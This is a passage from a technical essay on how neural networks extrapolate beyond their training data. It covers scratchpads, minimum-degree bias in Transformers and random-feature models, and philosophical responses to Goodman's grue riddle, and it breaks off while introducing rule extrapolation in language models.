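The scratchpad works because it removes most of the extrapolation. With ±1 inputs, each new parity is the old parity times the next input, a function of degree 2. All four combinations of old parity and next input occur even in short examples, so training covers the function's whole domain. The network still has to find the next 1 in a longer list, which the letters make easier. Training also shifted examples along the network's input window to cover every position. Even a network strongly biased toward low degree could learn each step easily.

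Lintilhac gives a mathematical version of this argument. It assumes an idealised learner that finds solutions with small weights and low sensitivity to changes in those weights. The upper limit on this learner's error grows exponentially with length in one pass, but only in proportion to length with written steps, because each step has degree 2 and the chance of any mistake is at most the sum of the chances at each step. These upper limits do not prove that one pass must fail, and actual training may behave differently from the idealised learner.

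A scratchpad does not always help. The Transformers in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* generalised well without one when finding the most frequent symbol in a list. Adding a scratchpad that looks natural to people but has no short RASP-L program slowed training and made the final answers less accurate on longer lists.

Long addition follows a similar pattern. The first digit of a sum written in the usual order can depend on a carry that passes through every other digit. But if the sum is written in reverse, each digit depends only on the two digits being added and the carry, which the network can work out from what it has already written. With letters marking the positions, most networks trained on reversed sums of more than 40 digits were perfect on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. None generalised to these sums in the usual order until the researchers changed the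 training data so that carries of every length were equally common. The more varied examples eliminated shortcuts that work only for short carries, much as larger values of r eliminate rules that stop alternating.

The same paper noted in 2023 that even large language models could not reliably do addition or parity without careful prompting. Later models that write out their reasoning before answering can use the same scratchpad method.

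### Programs found inside trained Transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* found simple programs inside some Transformers that handle longer inputs. The study used small networks trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested on inputs of 51 to 150 symbols.

The method first rewrites the whole network as an equivalent program. It then removes every part that makes little difference to the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations such as "select the previous position". The extraction succeeds if the shortened program gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. For one network that finds the most frequent symbol, the full program had 16,201,616 lines and the shortened one had three. The shortened program counts how often each symbol occurs and picks the symbol with the largest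 count.

| Type of task | Networks generalised to longer inputs | Program extracted | Networks did not generalise | Program extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The program extracted from a network that copies lists without repeated symbols was the one researchers had already proposed. It finds the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs whatever followed it.

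The evidence is weaker for the five formal languages on which networks generalised but no program emerged. The extraction method requires that a fixed linear step can replace the step that rescales the network's internal values. If it cannot, extraction can fail even when the network implements a short program. For the same reason, the six failed extractions from networks that did not generalise do not prove that those networks contain no short program.

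## Multiplication when inputs take three values

The polynomial theory so far assumes that every input is +1 or −1. Using a different pair of numbers only shifts and rescales each variable, which never changes a function's degree, but when inputs take three values, the choice of numbers can change the degree. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) tests whether the minimum-degree bias survives when inputs take more than two values.

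The main test used fifteen inputs, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. The target was x1x2, and the other thirteen inputs had no effect. In every training example, at least one of the two factors was 1. The training data therefore included 1 multiplied by each value, but no products in which both factors were −1 or 0. As in the two-valued problem, (1 − x1)(1 − x2) = 0 on the seen region, so the minimum-degree interpolator is again x1 + x2 − 1.

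Squares no longer drop out of the polynomials, because x² is 0 when x is 0 and 1 otherwise. Cubes reduce to x, since x³ = x for all three values. A function of x1 and x2 therefore needs at most nine terms, from a constant up to x1²x2². Since x² has degree 2, the highest possible degree is 4.

### The smaller of the two factors

With a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 10^−4, the Transformer's coefficients fluctuated for the first half of training and then settled close to those of

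(x1 + x2 − x1² + x1x2 − x2² + x1²x2²)/2.

Pushkin and colleagues leave the polynomial in this form. At all nine points it equals min(x1, x2), the smaller of the two factors. At (0, −1), for example, the terms in brackets add up to −2, so the polynomial equals −1.

| x1, x2 | Region | Target x1x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | Degree-4 polynomial | min(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | unseen | 1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
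| −1, 0 | unseen | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, 1 | seen | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0, −1 | unseen | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 0, 0 | unseen | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | seen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | seen | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, 0 | seen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | seen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pushkin and colleagues caution that the coefficients came very close to ±1/2 but never equalled it, so the exact limit is a hypothesis. Their reported coefficients imply outputs of about −1.00 at three of the unseen points and −0.02 at (0, 0). The error at (0, 0) accounts for nearly all of the difference between the coefficients and ±1/2.

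The point (0, 0) is also the only one that distinguishes min(x1, x2) from two other simple explanations. If the network had a leakage of one half, it would output the average of the target and the minimum-degree interpolator, which is −1 at the first three unseen points and −0.5 at (0, 0). If it instead followed the interpolator but replaced any value below −1 with −1, it would output −1 at all four points. The network outputs −0.02 at (0, 0), close to the 0 that min(x1, x2) gives, which rules out both alternatives.

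### Inspectors and gearboxes

Suppose two inspectors each rate a part as "fail" (−1), "unsure" (0) or "pass" (1). In the training data, at least one of them always passes the part, and the overall rating matches the other inspector's. Taking the lower rating is a sensible rule, whereas multiplication would pass a part that both inspectors had failed. But if the same training data describe a vehicle, where x1 is the direction of the motor and x2 is the setting of its gearbox (reverse, neutral or forward), multiplication is correct, because a motor running backwards through a reversing gearbox drives the wheels forwards.

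One might also assume that a better rating from either inspector never worsens the result, which is consistent with the training data. This assumption forces the output to −1 at the three unseen points that include a −1, because the output is still −1 when the other input is raised to 1. At (0, 0), the output can be −1 or 0. This leaves two completions with legal labels, min(x1, x2) and the minimum-degree interpolator with its outputs below −1 raised to −1. Logicians use both as versions of AND for statements that may be true, false or undecided.

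If multiplication is the intended function, min(x1, x2) is correct at one of the four unseen points, and the minimum-degree interpolator is correct at none. Their mean squared errors on those points are 1.5 and 6.25, respectively. Always outputting 0 on those points would give an error of 0.25.

### Which measure predicted the result?

Degree was a poor predictor of what the network learned. The network could have fitted the data with a function of degree 1, but it learned one of degree 4, which is the highest possible degree and higher than the target's.

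Description length explains the result better, but only if the description language is chosen after seeing the result. As with the two-valued product, min(x1, x2) and x1x2 are equally short in a language with both operations built in, so a preference for short descriptions doesn't favor either. Written as polynomials, the target has one term, the minimum-degree interpolator has three and the learned function has six. A fair test would fix the language before training, as in the work that proposed RASP-L for Transformers.

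Sensitivity, the measure favoured in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, also fits the result, although the paper's theory covers only two-valued inputs. The nine points form 18 pairs that differ in only one factor. The output changes in 10 of these pairs for min(x1, x2), in 12 for the target and in all 18 for x1 + x2 − 1. No interpolator changes in fewer than 10 pairs. But several others also change in exactly 10, including the one that outputs 0 at every unseen point, so low sensitivity does not single out min(x1, x2) either.

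Alternatively, the network may copy similar examples. Pushkin and colleagues mention that the influence of nearby samples might drive Transformers' behaviour. If each unseen point takes the label of the closest training example, the result is again min(x1, x2) at all four points. For instance, the closest example to (−1, 0) is (−1, 1), which has the label −1. The network may therefore have learned either a short rule or something more like a comparison with known cases.

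Repeating the experiment with inputs from −2 to 2 could distinguish between these explanations. The function min(x1, x2) would no longer fit the training data, because 1 × 2 is 2 but the smaller factor is 1. At (2, 2), copying the closest example gives 2, the minimum-degree interpolator gives 3 and multiplication gives 4.

Pushkin and colleagues trained a Transformer on inputs from −2 to 2, but the target was always 1 and one input was fixed at 1. The network learned the constant function and ignored the fixed input. A preference for low degree and a preference for short descriptions both predict this, so the experiment does not distinguish between them. Results from one target and one missing region show that the minimum-degree bias is not universal in Transformers, but they do not establish what replaces it.

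### An unfinished run at a smaller learning rate

The learning rate may matter as much as the number of values. Abbe and colleagues' Transformer reached the minimum-degree interpolator of the two-valued product at a learning rate of 10^−5. When Pushkin and colleagues used that rate for the three-valued product, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps. The coefficient of x1x2 was clearly not zero and seemed likely to end up the largest. Pushkin and colleagues conclude that the network was learning at least a quadratic function, which does not match the minimum-degree interpolator even allowing for leakage. This is a reasonable reading of the trend, but the final function remains unknown.

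The two studies also used different criteria for stopping training. Abbe and colleagues stopped once the training error was low enough, whereas Pushkin and colleagues continued, where they could, until the coefficients were stable. They suggest that smaller learning rates or earlier stopping may strengthen the minimum-degree bias.

Ma and colleagues' later experiments on the two-valued product give some support to the idea that the learning rate matters. They used rates that fell from 10^−3 to 10^−4, and their plain Transformer ended near AND, which is min(x1, x2) on two-valued inputs. So at these higher rates, one rule roughly describes the results for both two and three values. But their network was also smaller than Pushkin and colleagues', and they did not test three-valued inputs. No later study seems to have repeated the three-valued test.

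### Random features and the activation function

The bias can also disappear in random-feature models, where the theory is more complete. The result depends on the activation function, the fixed curve that each hidden unit applies to a weighted sum of its inputs.

Pushkin and colleagues trained these models on a target that was always 1, with x1 fixed at 1 and the other fourteen inputs able to take any real value. The minimum-degree interpolator is the constant 1. The table shows what the models learned with random weights of the usual size and with much smaller ones.

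| Activation function | Usual weights | Very small weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + z)² | 0.62 + 0.37x1 | 1.00 + 0.00x1 |
| ReLU | 0.56 + 0.43x1 | 0.56 + 0.43x1 |
| ReLU minus 1 | 0.78 + 0.22x1 | 1.00 + 0.00x1 |
| Softplus (a smoothed ReLU) | 0.79 + 0.21x1 | 1.00 + 0.00x1 |
| Sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) | 0.99 + 0.01x1 | 1.00 + 0.00x1 |

All these functions output about 1 when x1 is 1. If x1 changes to −1, the first model's output with the usual weights drops to about 0.25, while the sigmoid model's output barely changes.

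The difference comes from the squares of the inputs. As before, training favours terms that need a small sum of squared output weights. With two-valued inputs and the activation (1 + z)², a constant c needs a sum of about c²/4, and a term bx1 needs about b²d/4, where d is the number of inputs. When d is large, the constant needs a far smaller sum.

When an input can take more than two values, its square varies. Every hidden unit contains a similar positive mixture of these squares, which the network has to cancel to produce a constant output. It can then build the constant only from small differences between units, which raises the penalty to about c²d/6. Both penalties now grow with d, so neither term is negligible. Minimising c²/6 + b²/4 with c + b = 1 gives c = 3/5 and b = 2/5. Pushkin and colleagues prove that this is the limit for large networks with many inputs if each of the other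 inputs takes at least three values. They measured 0.62 and 0.37, close to this limit.

This also suggests why the sigmoid behaves differently. It equals 1/2 plus a function that changes sign when z does, so its expansion around zero has no squared term to cancel. The problem was worse with the activation (1 + z)⁴, where the model fitted the constant target with a quadratic function. Pushkin and colleagues conjecture that activations of higher degree can make the gap arbitrarily large.

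Very small random weights restore the bias because they shrink high-degree terms much more than low-degree ones. For polynomial activations with no missing powers, Pushkin and colleagues prove that the model then approaches an interpolator of the lowest possible degree, whatever real values the inputs take. ReLU is an exception in the table because shrinking all its weights only rescales each hidden unit, but subtracting 1 from ReLU's output removes the exception.

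But the lowest-degree function is not always the simplest. When the target was x2² + x2 + 1 and x1 was frozen at 1, many quadratic functions fitted the data. The model learned one that depended on x1, although the target did not.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) reports a similar dependence on scale in neural networks' bias towards simple functions. Networks with ReLU-like activations had this bias and failed on complex tasks. With other activations, the bias depended on the size of the values entering the activation functions, and making those values larger allowed networks to generalise on harder versions of modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock.

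The result also depends on the target. Random-feature models trained on the product x1x2, again with at least one factor equal to 1 but with real-valued inputs, stayed close to x1 + x2 − 1 with all four activations tested. The coefficient of x1x2 was at most 0.04. The function x1 + x2 − 1 is the only interpolator that adds a separate effect for each factor. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) describes a more general class of such rules, which handle new combinations by adding up contributions from parts that have already occurred together. A preference for additive rules would explain the product result without reference to degree, but it would not explain the Transformer's answer, min(x1, x2), which is not additive.

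### Replacing the numbers with points on a circle

For random-feature models, a different encoding restores the minimum-degree bias without shrinking the weights. It replaces −1, 0 and 1 with the third roots of unity, which are three points on a circle of radius 1 in the complex plane, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°. In the two-valued case, +1 and −1 are the points at 0° and 180° on the same circle.

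The encoding works because of a symmetry in the random weights. With ordinary numbers, a weight is as likely to be w as −w. Flipping its sign changes the sign of the odd powers of its input in a hidden unit and leaves the even powers unchanged, so any link between an odd and an even power cancels when averaged over many units. Two-valued inputs need only the powers 0 and 1, so this cancellation separates all the terms. Inputs that take the values −1, 0 and 1 also need the power 2, which is even like the power 0, so the constant and the square remain linked.

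Complex weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Rotating a weight by 120° turns the powers 0, 1 and 2 by three different angles, so all the links between them cancel. Each term then has a separate penalty that grows like d^k for degree k, as with two-valued inputs. Pushkin and colleagues prove that the model approaches the lowest possible degree as the numbers of hidden units and inputs grow, for any number of equally spaced points.

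This restores the bias but does not make its answers correct. Multiplying two points on the circle adds their angles, which is a different task from multiplying −1, 0 and 1. If at least one factor is always 1 in training, the minimum-degree interpolator is still x1 + x2 − 1. At each of the four unseen combinations, its output is 3 away from the correct point, whereas an output of 0 would be only 1 away.

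The theorem does not cover Transformers. Pushkin and colleagues' Transformer receives each input value as a separate symbol and learns its own representation of that value. If the researchers had written the three inputs as 0, 1 and 3 but kept the same labels, the network would have received the same symbols and trained in the same way, but the function that was x1 + x2 − 1 would have become quadratic.

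## Green and grue emeralds: simplicity depends on the description

Whether a function is low-degree depends on how its inputs are written as numbers, as the example of points on a circle showed for random-feature models. A puzzle about emeralds shows that the choice of label matters just as much, and that a preference for short descriptions has the same weakness.

Nelson Goodman published the puzzle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose that every emerald examined so far has been green. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date t, or blue and not examined before t. All the emeralds examined so far are therefore grue as well as green. If finding many green emeralds supports "all emeralds are green", then finding many grue ones seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as strongly. But the second generalisation implies that every emerald first examined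 after t will be blue. This could be true without any stone changing colour, as long as the emeralds examined before t are green and the rest are blue.

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past patterns do not guarantee future ones. Bread has always nourished people, but that does not guarantee it will tomorrow. Goodman thought that this problem needed no solution. As Speaks (2006) explains in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, he held that people justify rules of inference and the particular inferences they accept by checking each against the other. His "new riddle" is to say what the rules of induction are, given that some generalisations gain support from their instances and others do not.

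A ban on words that refer to a date would rule out "grue" only in a language that starts with "green" and "blue". Goodman showed this by defining a second word, "bleen". Blue things that someone examines before t are bleen, and so are green things that nobody has examined by then. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so in their language the ban would rule out "green".

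### One training file, two predictions

Let x be +1 if someone examines an emerald before t, and −1 otherwise. Let c be +1 for green and −1 for blue, and let g = cx. Then g is +1 for grue and −1 for bleen, and c = gx because x² = 1. All the data have x = +1, so x is a frozen bit.

| Generalisation | Colour c | Degree | Grue value g | Degree | Emeralds examined after t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 1 | 0 | x | 1 | green |
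| All emeralds are grue | x | 1 | 1 | 0 | blue |

The minimum-degree interpolator is the constant 1 in both encodings, so it predicts that emeralds after t will be green if the label is c, and grue, and therefore blue, if the label is g.

Minimum-degree learners share this problem with any learner that works only from the numbers, such as a Transformer, a decision tree or a search for the shortest program. When x is +1, g and c are equal, so a file of colours and a file of grue values contain the same numbers, even if some of the stones are blue or the file has further columns for size and clarity. The learner therefore treats both files alike. Unless its output for x = −1 is 0, which favours neither colour, that output means one colour if the label was c and the opposite colour if the label was g.

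The Gaussian calculation for frozen bits gives the same result. If the variances are equal, the best estimate once x changes is 0 under either label. If they fall steeply with degree, one encoding gives a fairly confident prediction of green and the other a fairly confident prediction of blue. A prior that treats the two encodings alike cannot favour either colour after t.

### Recoding the inputs

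Changing an input column can also change the answer. In the staircase lamp example with two switches, the label is x1x2 and the training data lacks (−1, −1). The minimum-degree interpolator, x1 + x2 − 1, outputs −3 there. Suppose we replace the column for the second switch with m, which is +1 when the switches are in matching positions and −1 otherwise. This loses no information, since x2 = x1m.

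In all three training examples, the label equals m. Every other interpolator in this encoding contains the degree-2 term x1m, so the minimum-degree interpolator is m. It outputs +1 on the missing combination, which matches the lamp exactly. But the doorbell with two buttons produces the same three training examples, and its label on the missing combination is −1. The minimum-degree interpolator therefore gets the doorbell wrong if we record m, but gets it right after rounding if we record the two buttons separately.

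*Gruesome Simplicity* (Priest, 1976) raised the problem for fitting polynomials to measured points. The simplest curve through a set of points depends on which quantities one plots. Suppose a round stain on a tablecloth covers four times as much cloth after two minutes as after one. A straight line through these two areas predicts that after three minutes the stain will cover seven times its first area. The stain's width doubles between the first and second minute, so a straight line through the two widths predicts that it will triple by the third. The stain would then cover nine times its first area.

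Other choices of quantity lead to any prediction one likes. Let y be the area as a multiple of its first value, let n be the number of minutes, and define

z = y + k(n − 1)(n − 2)

for some number k. The added part is zero at both measured times, so z and y have identical data. A straight line through them predicts z = 7 at three minutes, which makes the area 7 − 2k. With k = −1 the prediction is 9, and with k = 3 it is 1.

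Nobody would want to plot z, but its curve is a straight line, so complexity can't be the reason. The reason must be something that makes area or width a better quantity to extrapolate, such as a theory of how liquid spreads through cloth.

### Description length and the choice of language

A search for the shortest program fails on the emerald file because the file does not record what its label means. One could instead compare the two generalisations in a language that has words for colours and dates, but which one is simpler would then depend on the choice of language, as it previously depended on the encoding.

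The usual defence of description length is the invariance theorem. Call a language universal if one can write every possible program in it. For any two universal languages A and B, there is a constant k such that

|L_A(H) − L_B(H)| ≤ k for every hypothesis H,

where L_A(H) is the length of the shortest description of H in language A, and L_B(H) is the same for B. To see why, write an interpreter in A that can run any program written in B. The interpreter, followed by the shortest B program for H, is a description of H in A. So L_A(H) is at most L_B(H) plus the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works in the other direction. The constant is the length of the longer of the two interpreters. It depends on the languages but not on H.

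The gap in length between two hypotheses can therefore differ between languages by up to 2k. Suppose language A has a built-in test for green, so that "all emeralds are green" takes 10 bits and "all emeralds are grue" takes 30, because testing for grue also requires checking the date. Language B has a built-in test for grue, so the lengths are reversed. Each hypothesis then differs in length by 20 bits between the two languages, which is within the theorem's limit if k is at least 20. If a prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit, the odds are about a million to one in favor of green under A and in favor of grue under B.

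One reliable observation from the unseen region, after t, would refute one of the two generalisations. If observers record the wrong colour 10% of the time, each record is nine times as probable under the generalisation it matches as under the other, so seven records that agree are enough to overturn odds of a million to one. Examining more emeralds before t would not change the odds.

The theorem is more useful when the difference between two descriptions is large. If training on fifteen-input parity covers all inputs with at most ten entries of −1, a list of the labels takes 30,827 bits, while the parity program might take 50. Switching between two languages whose interpreters are a few thousand bits long cannot change which is shorter. But a rule that alternates up to ten entries of −1 and then stops was only about seven bits longer than parity in the scheme used earlier, and a language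 with that rule built in would make it the shorter of the two.

Holding out data would not reveal anything wrong with such a language. A learner that predicts a single stop, exactly at ten, gets every count up to ten right, just as grue with a fixed date t gives the right color for every emerald examined before t. But a learner that always predicts that the pattern will stop at the edge of its training data fails every such test, as minimum-degree extrapolation did on parity.

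### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that was meant to work for every computable pattern. One version takes a weighted average of the predictions of all computable hypotheses about a sequence of 0s and 1s. As Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), each hypothesis i gives a probability for the next symbol and has a positive starting weight w(i). The starting weights add up to at most 1, and the predictor adjusts the weights as symbols arrive. If the loss on each prediction is −log₂ p, where p is the probability given to the symbol that came next, then the total loss of the average exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log₂ w(i) on any sequence, however long.

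Sterkenburg (2016) argues that this does not justify Occam's razor, although it appears to. The argument, as he sets it out in his slides *Occam's data-compressor*, is that predictors of this type prefer simplicity and are reliable in essentially every case, so predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, he restates the argument in terms of priors and concludes that it has "no such justificatory force". He argues that the apparent preference for simplicity is better understood as an assumption of effectiveness, meaning roughly that the patterns worth considering are computable.

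The guarantee supports his conclusion because it holds for any positive weights. It would still hold if "all grue" had a million times the weight of "all green". With only these two hypotheses, the average would then predict blue for the first emerald after t. If that emerald were green, the predictor would lose about 20 bits, "all grue" would be refuted, and the predictor would make no further errors. This loss hardly matters over a long sequence, but it occurs at the first emerald after t, which is exactly the kind of case that extrapolation to an unseen region is about.

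No prior can spread its weight evenly over infinitely many hypotheses. If the hypotheses form a list, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero, which favours those near the top. But this doesn't justify favouring "all green" over "all grue", because the order of the list is a free choice and either can come first.

Usable predictors are also limited in how universal they can be. Sterkenburg presents an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Leonid Levin later made Solomonoff's approach rigorous by relaxing the requirement that the predictor be computable. Sterkenburg concludes that a more general form of Putnam's argument defeats this attempt too.

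### Entrenchment and natural kinds

Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue". People have used "green", and other words for the same things, in many successful predictions, and nobody has used "grue" in any. When two generalisations fit the evidence equally well but conflict, he recommended the one with the better entrenched terms. This avoids the symmetry between the definitions by relying on the words' histories, which differ. *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting* (Bonk, 2023) gives a similar account of curves, in which judgements of simplicity reflect experts' experience with different types of model.

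However, all the successful predictions come from before t. People who had always spoken of grue and bleen would have predicted the same stones with the same success, and entrenchment would then lead them to expect blue ones after t. Goodman could accept this, since he wanted to describe the rules behind accepted practice and did not think they needed a further guarantee. But someone who wants to know what colour the next emerald will be needs a reason to think the accepted practice will work.

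W. V. Quine appealed to natural kinds, which are groupings such as gold or tigers that correspond to real divisions in nature. He argued that learning requires a sense of similarity from the start. The encyclopedia entry *Natural kind* quotes his example of an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle. The animal will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. If all stimuli seemed equally similar to the red circle, the animal could never form a habit. In another passage, reproduced in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine suggests that natural selection probably produced this sense of similarity, and that science later replaces it with similarities based on theory.

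Quine's argument gives a plausible reason why human categories are mostly useful. But natural selection, too, has acted only before t. An animal that would expect blue emeralds after the year 2100 would so far have behaved just like its neighbours and left as many descendants. It might need some kind of calendar to form that expectation, and evolution tends not to produce extra machinery without a benefit. This could explain why no animal has a sense of grue, but needing less machinery is not evidence that a mechanism's predictions will be right after t.

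### Norton's argument from symmetry

Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, adds that an appeal to natural kinds requires a workable account of what they are. His own reply begins with the symmetry between the two vocabularies, which Goodman needs to argue that no account of induction can favour green. But if the symmetry is perfect and no other facts break it, the two descriptions probably refer to the same facts, like a length given in inches and in centimetres. In that case, no account of induction should choose between them.

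Norton imagines a universe in which all lengths and times double overnight and all masses halve. The speed of light and Planck's constant keep their values and, leaving gravity aside, no measurement could reveal the change. An emerald that reflected green light at 550 terahertz would now reflect infrared light at 275 terahertz, but clocks would run at half speed and every instrument for measuring colour would have changed in the same way. "Emeralds stay green" and "emeralds turn infrared" would then differ only in their units, so it does no harm that past observations support both.

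For ordinary emeralds, other facts break the symmetry between green and grue. Norton notes that gems of the same type generally share physical properties such as colour, but not properties like grue. This fact justifies the step from the examined emeralds to all emeralds. More broadly, Norton holds that no rule of induction is valid everywhere and that each inductive inference depends on facts about its subject.

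However, people learned this fact about gems from stones they examined before t, and those stones fit equally well with the rival claim that gems of one type share their grue-like properties. Gemologists therefore need further facts to justify the usual version, and their evidence for those facts also comes from before t. Norton accepts that his account leads to further inductions in gemology and chemistry, and leaves the defence of its success to other work. He claims only that the symmetry of grue and green adds no difficulty beyond Hume's.

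A learner that receives the emerald file falls between Norton's two cases. The symmetry is perfect within the file, because the columns for colour and grue are identical. Outside the file, green and blue are different colours, and someone will eventually look at an emerald after t and see one or the other. The two generalisations are therefore real alternatives, but the data don't include the facts that could decide between them. The designer may know those facts, but they can help the learner only if the designer adds them to the data or builds them into the prior or the encoding.

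### Emeralds as a random sample

Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, ask which generalisations would be reliable under ideal conditions. They require random sampling, so that every group of a given size is equally likely to be the sample. They also require "domain stability", which means the objects' own properties do not depend on which objects are sampled.

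Under these conditions, examining a stone doesn't affect whether it is green, but it can affect whether it is grue, because a green stone is grue only if someone examines it before t. Suppose there are twenty emeralds, and ten chosen at random all turn out to be green. If all twenty are green, this result was certain. If all twenty are grue, the other ten are blue, and the chance of picking exactly the ten green stones was 1 in 184,756.

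Thorn and Schurz also show why some simpler replies fail. A ban on words that refer to particular times or places would make it impossible to estimate from a random sample how many members of a group were born in France. Another reply is to accept a property only if the sampled objects would still have had it outside the sample. This rules out grue but allows a property such as "fits the exact description of stone 1, or of stone 2, and so on through the sample, or is blue". A program that memorises its training examples and gives an arbitrary answer everywhere else has the same structure.

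A third reply, from Wolfgang Freitag, rejects a generalisation if the evidence for it depends on knowing that the objects are in the sample. Thorn and Schurz's counterexample is Tamara, who can see only whether an emerald is grue and does not know the date. She finds that every emerald in her sample is grue. Later she learns that she examined them all before t, and works out that they are green. Only her evidence for green depends on the date, so Freitag's rule would have her expect more grue emeralds. Thorn and Schurz think she should expect green ones, and they are surely right, since her stones are no different from anyone else's. A learner may therefore need to extrapolate in a different variable from the one it receives.

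The random-sampling argument is the strongest of these replies, but its conditions often fail when there is an unseen region. If mines that open after t reach a different kind of rock, the emeralds examined before t are not a random sample of all emeralds. More generally, if inputs with x = −1 cannot occur in training, the argument works only if x does not affect the label and is unrelated to anything else that does.

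These conditions do help to explain which frozen bits a learner can safely ignore. The bakery's radio meets them, and its oven does not.

### Simplicity without a chosen language

Simplicity depends on language, so a defender of Occam's razor must choose a vocabulary before calling green the simpler hypothesis. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) shows that any theory, however complicated, can be written as one short equation, Ξ = 0, by defining Ξ as a quantity that is zero exactly when everything in the theory holds. In a later version of the paper, he calls dependence on language "fatal" for attempts to judge theories by the length of their shortest program.

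His solution is to admit only reformulations that preserve what people can measure and how precisely they can measure it. A direct measurement gives a value with one connected range of error, such as 20 ± 1 degrees, never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". If someone with a slightly inaccurate clock examines a new green emerald at about time t, the result is a single small region in terms of colour and time, but it splits in two in terms of grue and time, because the emerald is grue if it was examined just before t and bleen if it was examined just after. The same difficulty arises if a green emerald turns up in a drawer years later and nobody knows when it was first examined.

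Scorzato defines the complexity of a theory as the length of its shortest formulation in any language that keeps the measurements intact. He concludes that grue is not directly measurable and has to be worked out from a colour and a date. A theory about grue therefore needs an extra definition, which makes "all emeralds are green" simpler. The trick with Ξ also fails, because nobody can measure Ξ directly with the required precision.

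This asymmetry between green and grue is real, but it depends on facts about measurement that a file of +1s and −1s does not contain. It also does not settle whether the simpler theory is more likely to be true. Scorzato says a solution to Goodman's riddle should not have to show that it is, because that would require solving Hume's problem. He aims to state the rule scientists follow to choose between theories. If his account is right, scientists have a consistent reason to call green simpler, but they still need a reason to expect green emeralds after t.

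Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, calls the standard justifications for using simplicity to find the truth "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". He proposes instead that preferring simplicity limits how many times a learner changes its mind before reaching the truth. Suppose emeralds are either always green or switch from green to blue at some unknown time. A learner that assumes "always green" until a blue emerald appears will change its mind at most once. A learner that starts by expecting a switch must eventually change to "always green" if none comes, and a later switch would then force a second change.

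Even this argument depends on how one lists the possibilities. If someone who thinks in terms of grue started from "always grue, or a switch from grue to bleen at some unknown time", the same reasoning would favour "always grue". The argument also concerns how a learner reaches the truth as more evidence arrives, so it offers little help to someone who must predict before seeing any data from the unseen region.

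### Reasons to trust an encoding

The philosopher Elliott Sober doubts that simplicity has any general justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, he argues that appeals to parsimony always rest on background assumptions about the subject, and that these assumptions may have nothing in common across subjects. Justifying minimum-degree extrapolation requires defending the assumption that the encoding suits the problem.

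The defence is easy for emeralds. Their colour comes from traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal, and the date someone looks at a stone does not affect either. The colour label should therefore not depend on x, so a constant is the right guess.

For some other frozen inputs, a label like grue gives the correct prediction. Suppose a car's gear lever has always been in "drive" (x = +1), and the label c is +1 when the car moves forwards and −1 when it moves backwards. With c as the label, the minimum-degree interpolator predicts that the car will still move forwards in reverse gear. With g = cx, it predicts that the car will move in the direction shown by the lever, which is correct. The arithmetic is the same as for grue, so the form of g does not make it a bad variable.

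The bakery can solve its oven problem in a similar way. It could record how much each loaf warms up per degree of difference between the oven air and the loaf, instead of the total warming. This number should stay roughly the same when someone turns the oven off, and the minimum-degree interpolator would carry it over unchanged. In a cold oven the temperature difference is zero, so the predicted warming would be zero too. The prediction is now right because the baker built the knowledge that heat flows from warmer things to cooler ones into the label.

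Researchers could test whether people usually choose good encodings. They could collect old datasets in which an input stayed constant for years and later changed, and count how often the change affected the label as people had originally recorded it. If it rarely did, ignoring constant inputs would be a reasonable default for data recorded in people's usual terms.

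## Strings that break one of two rules

A language model gives a probability to each possible next symbol after any prompt, meaning the beginning of a string. This includes impossible prompts, which could never begin a string in its training data. The data therefore don't determine how these prompts continue, just as emeralds observed before time t don't determine the colour of emeralds after t.

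*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) studies impossible prompts using artificial languages whose strings obey two rules. In one language, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and every a comes before every b, as in ab, aabb and aaabbb. A network trained on these strings then has to continue a prompt that breaks the order rule.

One such prompt, bbaab, has b's before a's, and no continuation can change that. It contains two a's and three b's, so the counting rule can still hold if the continuation has one more a than b. The shortest such continuation is a single a, which gives bbaaba. Mészáros and colleagues use the term "rule extrapolation" for keeping the unbroken rule.

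In the training strings, no a ever follows a b. To balance bbaab, the network must write an a somewhere after a b, which breaks the order rule again.

### Six languages and five kinds of network

The experiment compared five types of network: Transformers, LSTMs, a linear model, Mamba (a newer design that reads a string in order and keeps a running summary of it) and xLSTM (a recent extension of the LSTM). The researchers trained each type five times on each of six languages, from different random starting points. The training strings had up to 256 symbols. The language of a's and b's has only 128 legal strings that short, and the training set contained all of them.

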